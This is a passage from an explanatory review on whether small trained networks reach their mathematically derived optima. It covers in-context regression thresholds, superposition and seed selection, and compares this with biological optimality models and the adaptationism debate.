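Raventós and colleagues trained their main network, which had eight layers, for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step. They used D = 8, up to 16 examples per sequence and a noise variance of 0.25. With pools of up to about 64 rules, the network matched the pool-based predictor and did badly on new rules. With larger pools, it moved towards ridge regression. Its loss on the training rules was then above the minimum, but its error on new rules was well below the pool-based predictor's.

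Each rule appears in two million training sequences when the pool has 64 rules, but in only about 3,900 when it has 32,768. To test whether too little training explained the departure, the researchers gave the networks more data, using either batches up to four times as large or twice as many steps. For pools of about 1,000 to 16,000 rules, the extra data moved the predictions away from ridge, as expected. For pools of about 32,000 rules or more, it moved them closer to ridge. The researchers call the turning point between these sizes the task-diversity threshold. The two formulas still differ clearly at the threshold, since the pool-based predictor remains much worse on new rules.

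A smaller, four-layer network had its threshold at roughly 2,900 rules, and training it for two million steps instead of 500,000 did not move the threshold. For pools of up to about 1,000 rules, the network came closest to ridge partway through training and then moved away from it. The time of closest approach grew as the number of rules to the power 0.47. For larger pools, the network was closest to ridge at the end of training. Raventós and colleagues read this as a change in the training dynamics and not just slow learning, but they note that the runs were finite and the learning rate was falling.

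Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the networks worse. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the main network had no effect. Doubling D roughly doubled the threshold.

To test whether the networks might store the pool imprecisely, the researchers replaced each rule in the pool-based formula with a small Gaussian cloud, using the cloud size that worked best on new rules. The transformer still beat this blurred version.

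*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), which studies a related task, separates the effect of having more tasks in the pool from the effect of having less data per task. It finds that the shrinking amount of data per task drives the switch between strategies, and that wider networks switch at larger pools. This fits what Raventós and colleagues saw below their threshold, but it doesn't explain why more data per rule pushed networks towards ridge above it.

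The derivation also has a gap, because the pool-based predictor is the best of all functions, while training can only find functions that the transformer can compute. Linear attention, a simplified transformer layer, is an extreme case. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) puts its transition, in the limit of very large systems, where the number of rules equals the number of input dimensions. But as Turnbull and Simon (2026) point out in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, such models cannot express the pool-based predictor at all. The best predictor they can compute is therefore a different function.

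### Solutions that appear and fade

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked two-layer transformers over 150,000 training steps for many pool sizes. By the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 rules resembled the pool-based predictor, and those trained on 362 or more resembled ridge. With 16 to 128 rules, the networks first moved toward ridge and then away from it, a pattern the paper calls transient ridge. Their error on new rules was lowest after about 2,600 steps with 16 rules and 14,700 steps with 128, and then rose again.

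Their explanation weighs a solution's loss against its complexity λ, using the free energy that Chen and colleagues applied to polygons. If ridge has the higher loss but the lower λ, it has the lower free energy early in training but not later. A larger pool delays the switch to the pool-based solution by narrowing the loss gap and making that solution more complex.

They could calculate the losses directly, and the gap did shrink. Their estimate of λ, taken from the finished networks, rose with the number of rules and passed the value for ridge at about the pool sizes where transient ridge began. But the estimate stopped rising above 32 rules, which the explanation does not predict. Above the threshold, no network ended at the pool-based solution, so they could not measure its λ there. The main experiment used only one seed.

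A more serious problem is that the formula predicts no threshold. With enough data, networks should always reach the solution with the lower loss, yet those trained on large pools stayed at ridge. Carroll and colleagues consider four possible explanations but reach no firm conclusion: limited capacity, too little training, a loss of flexibility late in training, and gradient descent not following the Bayesian formula. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which suggests that capacity plays some part. But 256 rules amount to only 2,048 numbers, and the network had 2.65 million weights. If capacity is the obstacle, it must limit the network's ability to compare the examples with every rule more than its ability to store the rules.

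In its simple form, the free-energy account also describes only moves from simple solutions to complex ones, whereas grokking in modular addition goes from memorised answers to a simpler method. Carroll and colleagues say that smaller terms in the formula can accommodate this. Including them makes the framework more general but harder to refute.

### Putting a number on complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same trade-off into a quantitative prediction. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the pool-based and ridge predictions. The weights come from the odds that a learner with a preference for simplicity would give the two:

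log odds of pool-based over ridge = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 × (K₁^β − K₂^β)

Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the pool-based predictor's training loss is than the ridge predictor's. K₁ and K₂ are the complexities of the pool-based and ridge predictors. To measure them, the researchers wrote each predictor as a program, compressed its code and data with standard compression software, and used the smallest file size. The pool-based program has to include the list of rules, so K₁ grows with the size of the pool.

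Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the free parameters α, β and γ to part of the data from each set of 11 training runs, then predicted the network's outputs at other pool sizes and training times. For regression, the predictions explained 97 percent of the variance on average. The predictions were similarly good on two other tasks, classification and estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a few draws.

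A complexity cost chosen after the fact could make almost any behaviour look optimal. This one could have failed, because the file sizes come from outside the training runs and three numbers have to cover a whole map of pool sizes and training times. It also led to a prediction about timing. Setting the log odds to zero gives the step at which the network should be halfway between the predictors, which is proportional to

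((K₁^β − K₂^β) / ΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would make the switch take four times as long. Since a larger pool raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, the time to switch should grow faster than the number of rules. In the urn task, the measured times followed the predicted curve except for the last two, where the networks moved more slowly than predicted. Raventós and colleagues measured slower growth, but for an earlier moment, when the network is closest to ridge, so both results can be right.

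Other parts of the account only redescribe what the networks did. Without β, it penalises complexity much too heavily, and without α, it predicts that networks memorise much too fast. The principle that a learner trades loss against description length therefore gets the timing wrong on its own, and the fitted exponents correct it. Wider networks memorise more, and the account represents this with a smaller fitted β but does not predict how much smaller. In three classification settings, the researchers also had to multiply the code size of the ridge-like predictor by five to get a good fit. Many networks also stalled partway to the pool-based solution. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes fixed this, but the effect depended on details such as warm-up length.

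*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) similarly uses description length to predict how much data a classifier should need before it switches from a simple feature to a more complex and more predictive solution. In one experiment, reliance on the simple feature peaked at medium amounts of data, as predicted.

Wurgaft and colleagues' account, like the free-energy formula, implies that a network with enough training will depart from ridge whenever the pool-based predictor has lower loss. They dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge. In their runs with 256 and 512 rules, the networks approached both predictors, but they approached the pool-based one faster. This makes a later departure from ridge plausible, but the runs don't show one because the distance to ridge was still shrinking when training stopped.

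### A race between circuits

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) changed only how fast one part of a network learns. If loss and complexity alone determine which solution the network reaches, this change should not affect it. They used Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The network can either memorise the chains in its training pool or count which symbols follow which in the current sequence, a method that also works for new chains.

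One of the two thresholds is at about 94 chains, where networks begin to learn the general method instead of going straight to memorising. Slowing the learning of the general circuit, without changing the architecture or the loss, roughly doubled this threshold. Telling the network which chain it was seeing, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold tenfold. At the threshold, the outcome depended on the seed, and some of 64 networks learned the general method early while others never learned it.

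Between the two thresholds, networks learn the general method and later replace it with memorised chains. This replacement takes longer as the pool grows, and extrapolation puts the delay at infinity for a pool of about 7,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues attribute this second threshold to limited capacity. If they are right, networks trained on larger pools keep the general method because they cannot represent anything better, rather than because training fails to reach the optimum.

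A race can occur without an explicit complexity penalty, and simpler models can show the same split. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the test loss rises during training when there are 10 rules and falls steadily when there are 100.

### Ridge as an unfinished version of the optimum

Turnbull and Simon explain the order of learning without fitting curves to training runs. They study kernel regression, which predicts from similarity to the training examples and can't learn new features. They write the pool-based predictor as a sum of polynomial terms and show that kernel regression learns the terms in order of degree. The first term is the average rule of the pool. The next terms multiply an example's output, its input and the new input, and together they approximate ridge. Later terms depend on finer statistics of the pool, such as its skew and kurtosis (roughly,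 how heavy its tails are), and move the prediction towards the memorised rules.

The pool with slopes 1 and −1 shows why stopping early gives ridge regression. Suppose a learner sees one example at x = 1 and can estimate the slope only by multiplying the example's output by a constant. The constant with the lowest error on this pool is 0.8, which gives the ridge estimate. Moving the estimate closer to 1 or −1 requires higher powers of the output.

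On this account, the number of rules matters only because a large random pool resembles a Gaussian. Turnbull and Simon tested this with four rules in three dimensions, placed so that their average was zero and their spread was equal in all directions. A network with fixed random features learned to handle new rules almost perfectly and had not memorised the original four after a billion training samples.

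They then trained 12-layer transformers, which do learn features, on pools of 256 rules with different kurtosis. With an ordinary random pool, the network approached ridge and then memorised. With the kurtosis reduced to 30 percent, it memorised later, and with no kurtosis it stayed near ridge throughout training. The pool-based optimum differed too little between pools to explain the delay.

This result is hard to reconcile with file size as the measure of complexity. All the pools had 256 rules, and those with altered kurtosis were symmetric, so half of their rules were the negatives of the other half. A symmetric list has a shorter description, so a learner that penalises description length should have memorised it sooner. Wurgaft and colleagues tested only randomly drawn pools, in which the number of rules, the length of the list and the closeness to a Gaussian increase together.

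## Random seeds, local minima and which runs get reported

Different seeds can lead to different solutions, so researchers have to decide how many runs to do and which to show. The superposition studies made different choices.

### How researchers chose their runs

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each point of their phase diagrams and averaged the best nine. When they studied how features are arranged in a plane, they kept only the run with the lowest loss.

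Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of network on small, fixed datasets to see when it memorises individual examples instead of learning features. In some experiments they too kept the seed with the lowest training loss. They averaged their test-loss curves over four runs, each with a different random dataset. Guo and colleagues ran ten seeds at several settings, found that the results barely differed, and then used one seed for most settings.

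Keeping the lowest-loss run is a sound way to look for an optimum. The minimum possible loss can't be higher than the loss of any trained network, so the best run gives the tightest upper bound. But keeping only that run is a circular way to test whether training reaches the optimum, because it discards the runs that didn't.

If a share h of all runs reaches the optimum, the best of k runs reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − h)^k:

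| Hit rate | Best of 10 runs | Best of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent |
| 10 percent | 65 percent | 99.5 percent |
| 90 percent | almost 100 percent | almost 100 percent |

A reader who sees only the best of 50 runs can't tell whether 10 percent or 90 percent of them reached the optimum. If each run has only a 1 percent chance of reaching it, the best of 50 usually falls short, and the researcher would then report the second-best solution as the best. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, no run turned a pentagon into a hexagon, so someone who saw only the runs that started from squares would have taken the pentagon for the optimum.

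Two methods can rank differently by their best runs than by their medians. *Memetic Search for Supersingular Elliptic Curves over 𝔽ₚ* (2026) compares random search with a memetic algorithm, which combines evolutionary search with local improvements. Each method had 30 runs per problem size, scored by distance from the target. On the largest problem, the memetic algorithm's best run got within 3 of the target, while random search's best got within 310. But the memetic algorithm's median distance was 8,742, compared with about 2,750 for random search, because many memetic runs got trapped in local minima.

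### What averaging does to a boundary

Discarding only the worst of ten runs is a milder form of selection. If 90 percent of runs reach the optimum, all ten do so at 35 percent of the points in a diagram, and the best nine do so at 74 percent. Discarding the worst run can therefore hide occasional failures but not frequent ones. If only 50 percent of runs succeeded, about four of the remaining nine would still be failures.

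Averaging runs is also a problem, because the average of two solutions may not be a solution. In the network with two features and one hidden dimension, suppose that at five neighbouring points in the diagram, 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent of runs store the second feature. The average length of its direction then falls smoothly from about 0.9 to 0.1, although the length in each network is close to one or zero. Plotting only the best run at each point would instead show a sudden jump, and neither plot would show that the runs reached different solutions.

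The boundaries in Elhage and colleagues' trained diagrams still look abrupt after averaging across runs. This suggests that most runs agreed except very close to the boundary, which is better evidence than a diagram of the best runs would have been.

Average losses can mislead in the same way. In Chen and colleagues' six-feature network, the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and the best pentagon has a loss of 0.062. If half the runs ended at each, the average loss would be 0.055, which matches neither solution.

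### What a ten-seed check can establish

When ten runs agree, a different outcome could still have a probability of up to 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Guo and colleagues have stronger evidence because they repeated the check at several widths. They also checked the transition between partial and full representation, where random variation should grow, based on physics. The spread in the stored fraction increased only mildly below the transition, and the spread in the loss had no peak there.

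Runs with different seeds can also reach the same suboptimal solution. In these networks, for example, running more seeds would not have corrected the biases that got stuck below zero. Networks with equal loss can still differ. All features in the main experiments are statistically identical, so when a network stores only some of them, chance must determine which ones.

Running more seeds measures only the variation within one set-up. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated part of the study by Henighan and colleagues and found the same three regimes: memorised examples for small datasets, features for large ones, and a messier mix in between. But in Jermyn's networks the messy regime began at about 100 examples instead of 700, and the networks began to learn features at 20,000 instead of 5,000. Further runs gave the same discrepancy. Henighan and colleagues suspect that some training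 setting differed, but nobody identified it.

### Runs from different starting points

Neubauer and Assis published the weights from all 4,000 of their runs on the six-feature network. Half the runs started from a hexagon and half from noisy squares. The runs show that squares seldom turn into hexagons on sparse data, and they also show how much the final losses vary.

At the densest setting, where features were inactive 42.6 percent of the time, runs that started from a hexagon ended at two loss levels, about 0.15 and 0.25. Runs that started from squares ended at these levels and several others. Features that started with small weights and a very negative bias tended to stay at zero output, so the starting point partly determined the final loss.

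At 89.2 percent, the low-loss solutions included both pentagons and four-cornered shapes. The loss varied more among networks of the same shape than between the two shapes. The lowest-loss run therefore does not reliably show which shape is better, since its lead may come from small differences among networks of the same shape.

### Equal losses, different neurons

A rule based on loss also can't choose between solutions that have the same loss. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) found such solutions in a network that receives 512 sparse features compressed into 64 numbers and must recover them with 1,024 ReLU neurons. The paper calls a neuron monosemantic if nearly all of its response comes from one feature, which makes it easy to interpret. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features.

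Networks trained with different learning rates reached nearly the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of all features. A researcher who had tried only one learning rate could easily have concluded that the task requires the kind of neuron it produced.

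Jermyn and colleagues could also influence the outcome by changing the initial biases. When the biases start at about −1, no neuron is active at first. A small weight decay slowly moves the biases towards zero until the neurons begin to respond. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried. They weakly believe the solutions are separate local minima, because otherwise the networks would probably have kept drifting towards one kind of solution after the loss levelled off.

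More and less monosemantic networks do not have equal loss on every task. When the task was to output absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss. Negative starting biases were no longer enough to produce these networks reliably, and training also required a high learning rate or slower weight decay.

### Overlap that nothing requires

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can arise by chance even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. The post *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the work, explains how this happens in an autoencoder with n features and at least as many neurons. Exactly one feature is active at a time, with value 1, and the objective penalizes the sum of the absolute activations.

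One optimal solution gives each feature its own neuron. Two features can also share a neuron as an antipodal pair, with weights of 1 and −1. The network still reproduces both perfectly, and the penalty is the same as with separate neurons.

The starting weights determine which solution the network reaches. The penalty pushes all of a feature's weights towards zero with equal strength, while the pull to reproduce the feature is proportional to the size of each weight. The largest weight therefore tends to survive and the others vanish. With m neurons, the chance that any two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron is 1 in m. In half of those cases the two weights have opposite signs, so the features can share the neuron permanently. If the signs are the same, the features interfere, and at least one loses the neuron.

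With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of shared neurons is about

n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons when the network has 256 neurons, and still gives four when it has 4,096, or 16 per feature. Trained networks across this range followed the formula fairly closely.

The tie depends on the features never being active together. If they were, they would sometimes cancel in the shared neuron, and separate neurons would have a lower loss. It is an open question how often training would still end with shared neurons in that case. The result does show that a polysemantic neuron is not enough evidence that the loss favoured sharing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* draws the same distinction and asks for more direct evidence of superposition, namely recovering more features than the layer has dimensions.

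### Do wider networks vary less?

One reply to these concerns is that networks with two hidden dimensions are unusually hard to train, as Elhage and colleagues found. Henighan and colleagues report that differences between seeds shrink greatly above three dimensions, and Guo and colleagues' networks, which had widths of at least 10, hardly differed in loss. If so, picking the best run matters much less for the large-scale results than for the polygon drawings.

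The reply is right about the spread in loss, but the spread would shrink in larger networks even if each feature went wrong just as often. In the six-feature network, ending at a pentagon with one feature stuck at zero raises the loss by 43 percent. In a network with 10,000 features, one such mistake barely changes the total loss, and the number of mistakes varies little between runs relative to its average.

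A small spread among runs also doesn't show how far they are from the optimum. In deep classifiers, greater width made training more likely to end in neural collapse, even when solutions with a lower objective existed. The 1,024-neuron networks of Jermyn and colleagues had nearly equal losses, although their neurons differed greatly.

### What to report

A hit should be defined by the network's structure as well as its loss, since networks with equal losses can differ in structure. Neubauer and Assis, for example, grouped their networks by comparing the outputs for all 64 combinations of active and inactive features. Estimating the hit rate also requires enough runs. If the true rate is 10 percent, 200 runs will usually give an estimate within about four percentage points of it, whereas ten runs will contain no hits 35 percent of the time.

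Researchers in other fields sometimes report every run. *Agentic Global Optimization of Site-Disordered Crystalline Materials* (2026) tests search methods on 14 materials whose lowest-energy structure is known from checking every possibility. It lists how many energy calculations each of the five runs per method needed to find that structure, and marks unsuccessful runs with a dash. The simplest method, a random walk, succeeded on only five of the materials.

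For neural networks, the full distribution of final losses is just as useful, as are the loss gaps of the best and median runs. If one run reached the hexagon and most of the others ended at the best pentagon, the best run would have no gap and the median run would have a gap of 28 percent. A report should also describe the starting weights and biases exactly. Neubauer and Assis call their noisy squares "random" starts, but these are quite different from the independent random directions that Guo and colleagues used.

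Finally, researchers can start a run at the derived optimum itself and train it on the same objective as the others. This helps to separate a wrong derivation from a failure of training:

| Run started at the derived optimum | Ordinary runs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| stays there | most end at the same solution | training usually reaches the solution |
| stays there | most end at a higher loss | training usually misses it |
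| stays there | some end at a lower loss | the solution is not the global minimum |
| moves to a lower loss | any result | the solution is not a minimum of the objective used in training |

The results of Neubauer and Assis on the sparsest data fit the second row. On denser data, where the hexagon is no longer optimal, some of their runs moved away from it to a lower loss, as in the last row.

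## Optimality models in biology and what they license

Biologists compared calculated optima with real animals long before anyone trained a toy network, and they have argued for decades about what a match proves. John Maynard Smith reviewed their method in 1978, and he and Geoff Parker returned to it in 1990. To build an optimality model, a biologist specifies the strategies an animal could follow, the constraints, and a currency, which is the quantity that natural selection supposedly maximises, such as eggs fertilised per minute. The biologist then calculates which strategy yields the most of this currency and measures what the animals do. The currency corresponds to a network's objective with the sign reversed, and the strategies and constraints together form the constraint set.

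### How long a dung fly should copulate

Yellow dung flies mate around fresh cattle droppings, where the females lay their eggs. After copulating, a male stays on the female and fends off rivals until she finishes laying. A longer copulation lets him fertilise more of her eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before, and he could spend that time looking for another female.

Parker (2021), in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*, recalls that he measured the returns by irradiating some males, whose sperm could still fertilise eggs, though the eggs never hatched. He could then count the unhatched eggs to work out how many each male had fertilised. On average, the last male to mate fertilised over 80 percent of the eggs still to be laid. Males in the study population gained 0.23 fertilised eggs per minute of reproductive activity.

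A male should stop when the gain from one more minute falls to his average gain per minute over the whole cycle of searching, copulating and guarding. Biologists call this rule the marginal value theorem. As an illustration with round numbers, let a male who copulates for t minutes fertilise a share 1 − e^(−0.05t) of the eggs, and let searching and guarding take 100 minutes. He then has to maximise

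(1 − e^(−0.05t)) / (100 + t)

| Copulation, minutes | Share of eggs fertilised | Clutches fertilised per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63 percent | 0.316 |
| 36 | 83 percent | 0.368 |
| 42 | 88 percent | 0.371 |
| 80 | 98 percent | 0.327 |

The best time is about 42 minutes. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reports that the real model, with measured values, also gave 42 minutes, while the observed time was about 36. A version that allows for the behaviour of competing males gave a similar answer.

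In the illustration, stopping six minutes early, a seventh of the predicted time, lowers the male's fertilisation rate by only 0.7 percent because the curve is so flat near its peak. Similarly, the linear autoencoders of Bao and colleagues had nearly minimal loss long before their hidden units lined up. Selection against stopping six minutes early would therefore be weak, which could explain the gap. But the gap could also come from a measurement error or from a drawback that the model leaves out, and we can't tell from the two averages which explanation is right.

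The researchers learned more from a larger discrepancy, which involved very small males. Small males copulate for longer than large ones, in the model because they transfer sperm more slowly and spend longer searching. But for very small males, the model predicted much longer copulations than anyone observed. It assumed that a male's sperm goes straight into the female's storage organs and pushes out the sperm already there. Tissue studies and isotope labelling then showed that the sperm first enters a separate chamber, and the female's own movements carry it from there into storage. Simmons and colleagues report that, with this correction, the predictions came close to the observed times for males of all natural sizes.

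### Sons and daughters in parasitic wasps

The second classic model concerns the share of sons among a wasp's offspring. In many parasitic wasps, a few mothers lay their eggs in the same host, and the young mate there before the daughters fly off. Brothers therefore compete with each other for mates. W. D. Hamilton called this local mate competition in 1967.

Let n mothers lay equally many eggs. One mother makes a share x of hers male, and each of the others makes a share y male. Her success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with. Per egg, this is

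(1 − x) + x/(x + (n − 1)y) × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)]

The solution is the share at which no mother gains by changing hers alone. Setting the slope in x to zero and then putting x = y gives

(n − 1) / 2n

Two mothers should each have 25 percent sons and five mothers 40 percent, and the share approaches 50 percent as the number of mothers grows. (Wasp sons develop from unfertilised eggs, and allowing for the effect of inbreeding under this system lowers the figure for two mothers to 21 percent.)

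To check the case of two mothers, give each of them 20 eggs and let the other mother have 5 sons and 15 daughters:

| Her sons | Her daughters | Females her sons mate with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 9.4 | 27.4 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

Both mothers would do better, with a total of 38 each, if each had a single son. But a mother who then switched to five sons would get 43, so the arrangement would not last. The predicted share is an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means no alternative can beat it once everyone follows it. It need not maximise anything for the group.

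Biologists disagreed about whether one set of sex ratios from the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* matched optimality predictions. Orzack and Sober (1994) collected their verdicts in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*. According to one book, the data met the predictions with "incredible precision", while another author saw "a great deal of scatter". Nobody had said beforehand how large a discrepancy would count as failure.

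The choice of statistical test can also decide the result. For a lone mother, the formula gives no sons, which would leave her daughters without mates. Lone mothers almost always have some sons, so a standard goodness-of-fit test rejects the model, because it divides by an expected number of zero. The correlation between predicted and observed shares of sons can still be high.

Orzack and others ran a stricter test on 12 strains of *Nasonia*, each bred from a single female. They measured several females per strain, so they could separate real differences between strains from chance. Most strains followed the predicted trends, but none closely matched the predicted values, and some fitted better than others. Orzack and Sober conclude that selection pushes the sex ratio in the predicted direction without making it optimal.

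### By-products and replacement stories

The best-known attack on this kind of reasoning is Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's 1979 paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Spandrels are the tapering spaces left where a dome rests on arches. In the basilica of San Marco in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists make the same mistake when they assume that each trait exists for a purpose. A trait may instead be a by-product of something else, or the result of how an embryo has to develop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* traces elements of the dispute back to the nineteenth century.

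Lewontin (1978), in *Adaptation*, had already written that selection "does not lead inevitably to adaptation". Genetics alone can prevent adaptation when the best version of a trait requires two different copies of a gene, as with the malaria protection that comes from carrying one sickle-cell copy. On average, only half the children of two such parents inherit the same combination, so selection can never give the whole population the best version.

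Gould and Lewontin also complain that when a prediction fails, a biologist can always replace the adaptive story behind it with another one, and never has to consider that the trait is not optimal.

The dung fly research shows how easily this could happen. In experiments, copulations without dung last about 10 percent longer. According to Simmons and colleagues, matings away from dung should be shorter if every male meets virgin females equally often at dung and away from it, because the female will probably mate again before laying. They should be longer if some males specialise in searching away from dung, because those males may need more time to find a female. Someone who knew only the copulation times could pick whichever assumption fitted. The correction for small males is much more convincing, because the evidence about sperm transfer came from outside the model.

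Modellers answer the charge of storytelling by arguing that a failed prediction shows that an assumption about the currency or the constraints was wrong, and that the model was only ever a test of those assumptions. Orzack and Sober quote a 1983 statement that optimality models "do not test the proposition that animals are optimal".

This describes the sperm-transfer case well, but if no result could count against optimality, a good fit can't count as evidence for it. Orzack and Sober therefore insist that a claim of optimality must be one that a test could have overturned.

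### Is selection enough to explain a trait?

Orzack and Sober separate three claims about a trait:

- Selection played some role in its evolution.
- Selection was an important cause.
- Selection alone is enough to explain the trait, and the trait is locally optimal.

"Locally" means that the trait is the best of the variants available to the species. For example, the fact that elephants cannot escape predators by flying is not evidence that their legs are suboptimal.

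Some of these claims can be true while others are false, because chance also changes populations. If a gene variant has an advantage s in a population of effective size N, chance outweighs selection when 2Ns is far below 1. With an effective size of 1,000 and an advantage of one in 100,000, 2Ns is 0.02, so selection operates but makes almost no difference. When 2Ns is about 1, selection is important, but a prediction that ignores chance will be wrong.

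Orzack and Sober test the claim of optimality with a "censored" model, which leaves out every evolutionary force except selection. The claim passes only if the model's predictions fit the data numerically, by an explicit statistical standard, and fit all individuals equally well. The second condition is needed because an average can match the prediction even when no individual does.

Their main example is a digger wasp whose females either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. A model predicts the best mix of the two. If the best mix were 60 percent digging, a population could reach it with every female digging 60 percent of the time, or with 60 percent of females always digging and the rest never digging. Only in the first population does each female follow the best strategy. In New Hampshire, the observed mix matched the model and the females did not differ significantly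 from each other, so Orzack and Sober accept that the behaviour is optimal there. The same model failed for a population in Michigan.

Even the New Hampshire result is not very secure. A female typically makes only about 12 of these decisions in her life. One who digs 60 percent of the time would dig about seven times and one who digs 40 percent of the time about five, but chance alone typically shifts each count by nearly two. Real differences between females could easily go unnoticed, and Orzack and Sober warn that having too few observations favours the optimality model. Ten training runs that happen to agree are weak evidence for the same reason.

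Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets, on digger wasps and on *Nasonia*, that included both the numerical test and the comparison of individuals. They propose collecting 40 or 50 such studies to test adaptationism, which they define as the thesis that selection alone explains most traits above the molecular level and that these traits are locally optimal. If 45 out of 50 traits passed, they would accept adaptationism.

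According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected in 1996 that local optimality is a separate claim from the importance of selection, and that a test of selection's importance should therefore not use optimality models. They also disputed how Orzack and Sober compare censored models with fuller ones.

The sickle-cell case supports the first part of the objection. Selection and ordinary inheritance can together explain how common the gene is, yet most people do not have the best combination. If the test required individuals to be optimal, this case would count against the thesis, even though selection is the main cause of the gene's frequency.

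Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, also doubts that optimal individuals are necessary. A model with more factors usually fits better just because it has more parameters to adjust, so he suggests that biologists also compare models of equal complexity, where one uses all its parameters to describe selection and another uses some of them to describe other causes.

### Three kinds of adaptationism and a weaker use of models

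Godfrey-Smith argues that the debate persists partly because people run together three positions:

- Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful, and constraints so few, that one can largely predict the outcome of evolution from selection alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the central question of biology and that selection answers it.
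- Methodological adaptationism recommends that researchers look for good design first, whatever they eventually find.

None of these views implies another. Godfrey-Smith suspects that Richard Dawkins holds the explanatory view without the empirical one. Dawkins can accept that most genetic change at the molecular level is random, because random change does not explain eyes or wings. The methodological view could be right even if most traits are far from optimal. If constraints are hard to detect, looking for deviations from a calculated optimum may be the best way to find them.

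Potochnik argues in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* that the value of optimality models does not depend on adaptationism. The strong use of a model includes the claim that selection is the only important influence on a trait. Potochnik holds that biologists seldom intend this and often make only a weak use of a model, to represent selection's influence. A mismatch between predicted and observed values then does not make the model worthless. But the weak use still needs evidence that the model represents selection's influence correctly, and that influence is hard to measure separately from others in a wild population.

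### How gradient descent differs from selection

For the dung fly, calculating the optimum takes a line of calculus because the strategy is a single number, but it is uncertain whether fertilisations per minute is the right currency and whether the model includes all the constraints. In a toy network, the objective and constraints are known because a programmer wrote them down, and the hard part is finding the optimum. Researchers have proved what the optimum is for the linear autoencoder and for modular addition with quadratic neurons, but not for 400 features in 30 dimensions.

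Networks also allow experiments that are impossible with wild animals. A researcher can train the same network from a hundred starting points, or change only the strength of weight decay. Dung flies have one evolutionary history, which nobody can rerun with a different way of transferring sperm.

Natural selection and gradient descent work differently, although the word "optimum" is used for both. Selection needs a population whose members differ in heritable ways, and the better variants leave more offspring. Gradient descent usually changes a single network, adjusting all its weights at once.

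Godfrey-Smith points out that what biologists call the power of selection is the power of variation and selection together, because being useful does not make a mutation more likely to occur. In gradient descent, usefulness does shape each change, because a weight moves in proportion to how steeply the loss falls as that weight changes. When there is a slope to follow, training is therefore far more direct than random mutation.

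Gradient descent cannot change a parameter when the slope is zero, as with the negative biases that kept some outputs at zero in the networks of Guo and colleagues. Mutations would still change such a bias at random, and over many generations it could drift back to a value where the output responds and selection can act on it.

Competition is also missing. The argument for an evolutionarily stable strategy assumes that a better variant will displace a worse one. A six-feature network that has settled into a pentagon doesn't compete with one that has settled into a hexagon, so the hexagon's lower loss has no effect on it. Something like selection happens only when a researcher trains ten networks and keeps the best, and even then the best network isn't used to produce new ones.

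Parts of one network can appear to compete, such as the frequencies within a neuron when a network learns modular addition. A head start matters more for these frequencies than it does under simple selection. A variant that always leaves 10 percent more offspring than its rival can start as one individual in a thousand and still catch up in just over 70 generations, but in the equations of He and colleagues, a frequency's early lead tends to widen. The linear autoencoder is closer to selection, because while its weights are small, the strongest direction overtakes the others even if it starts behind them.

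On the other hand, toy networks avoid one complication of sex-ratio models, in which the optimum changes as the population evolves because the best share of sons for one mother depends on what the other mothers do. A toy network's optimum doesn't change during training if the dataset and loss are fixed.

### Applying the biological test to networks

Orzack and Sober's test carries over with training runs in place of individual animals. The counterpart of a censored model is the prediction that minimising the objective alone determines where a run ends, whatever the seed, step size or time budget. Three results from networks give three different answers:

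| Trait | Evidence | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| the directions a linear autoencoder keeps | a proof that covers almost every starting point | minimising the loss is enough to explain the trait |
| the polygon in a six-feature network on very sparse data | many runs stop at a higher loss than the hexagon's | the loss is an important cause, but not enough |
| equal encoder and decoder lengths without weight decay | other starting weights give unequal lengths | the trait is a by-product of the starting point |

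The equal lengths are a spandrel in Gould and Lewontin's sense, and the neurons that features came to share by chance in the networks of Lecomte and colleagues are spandrels too.

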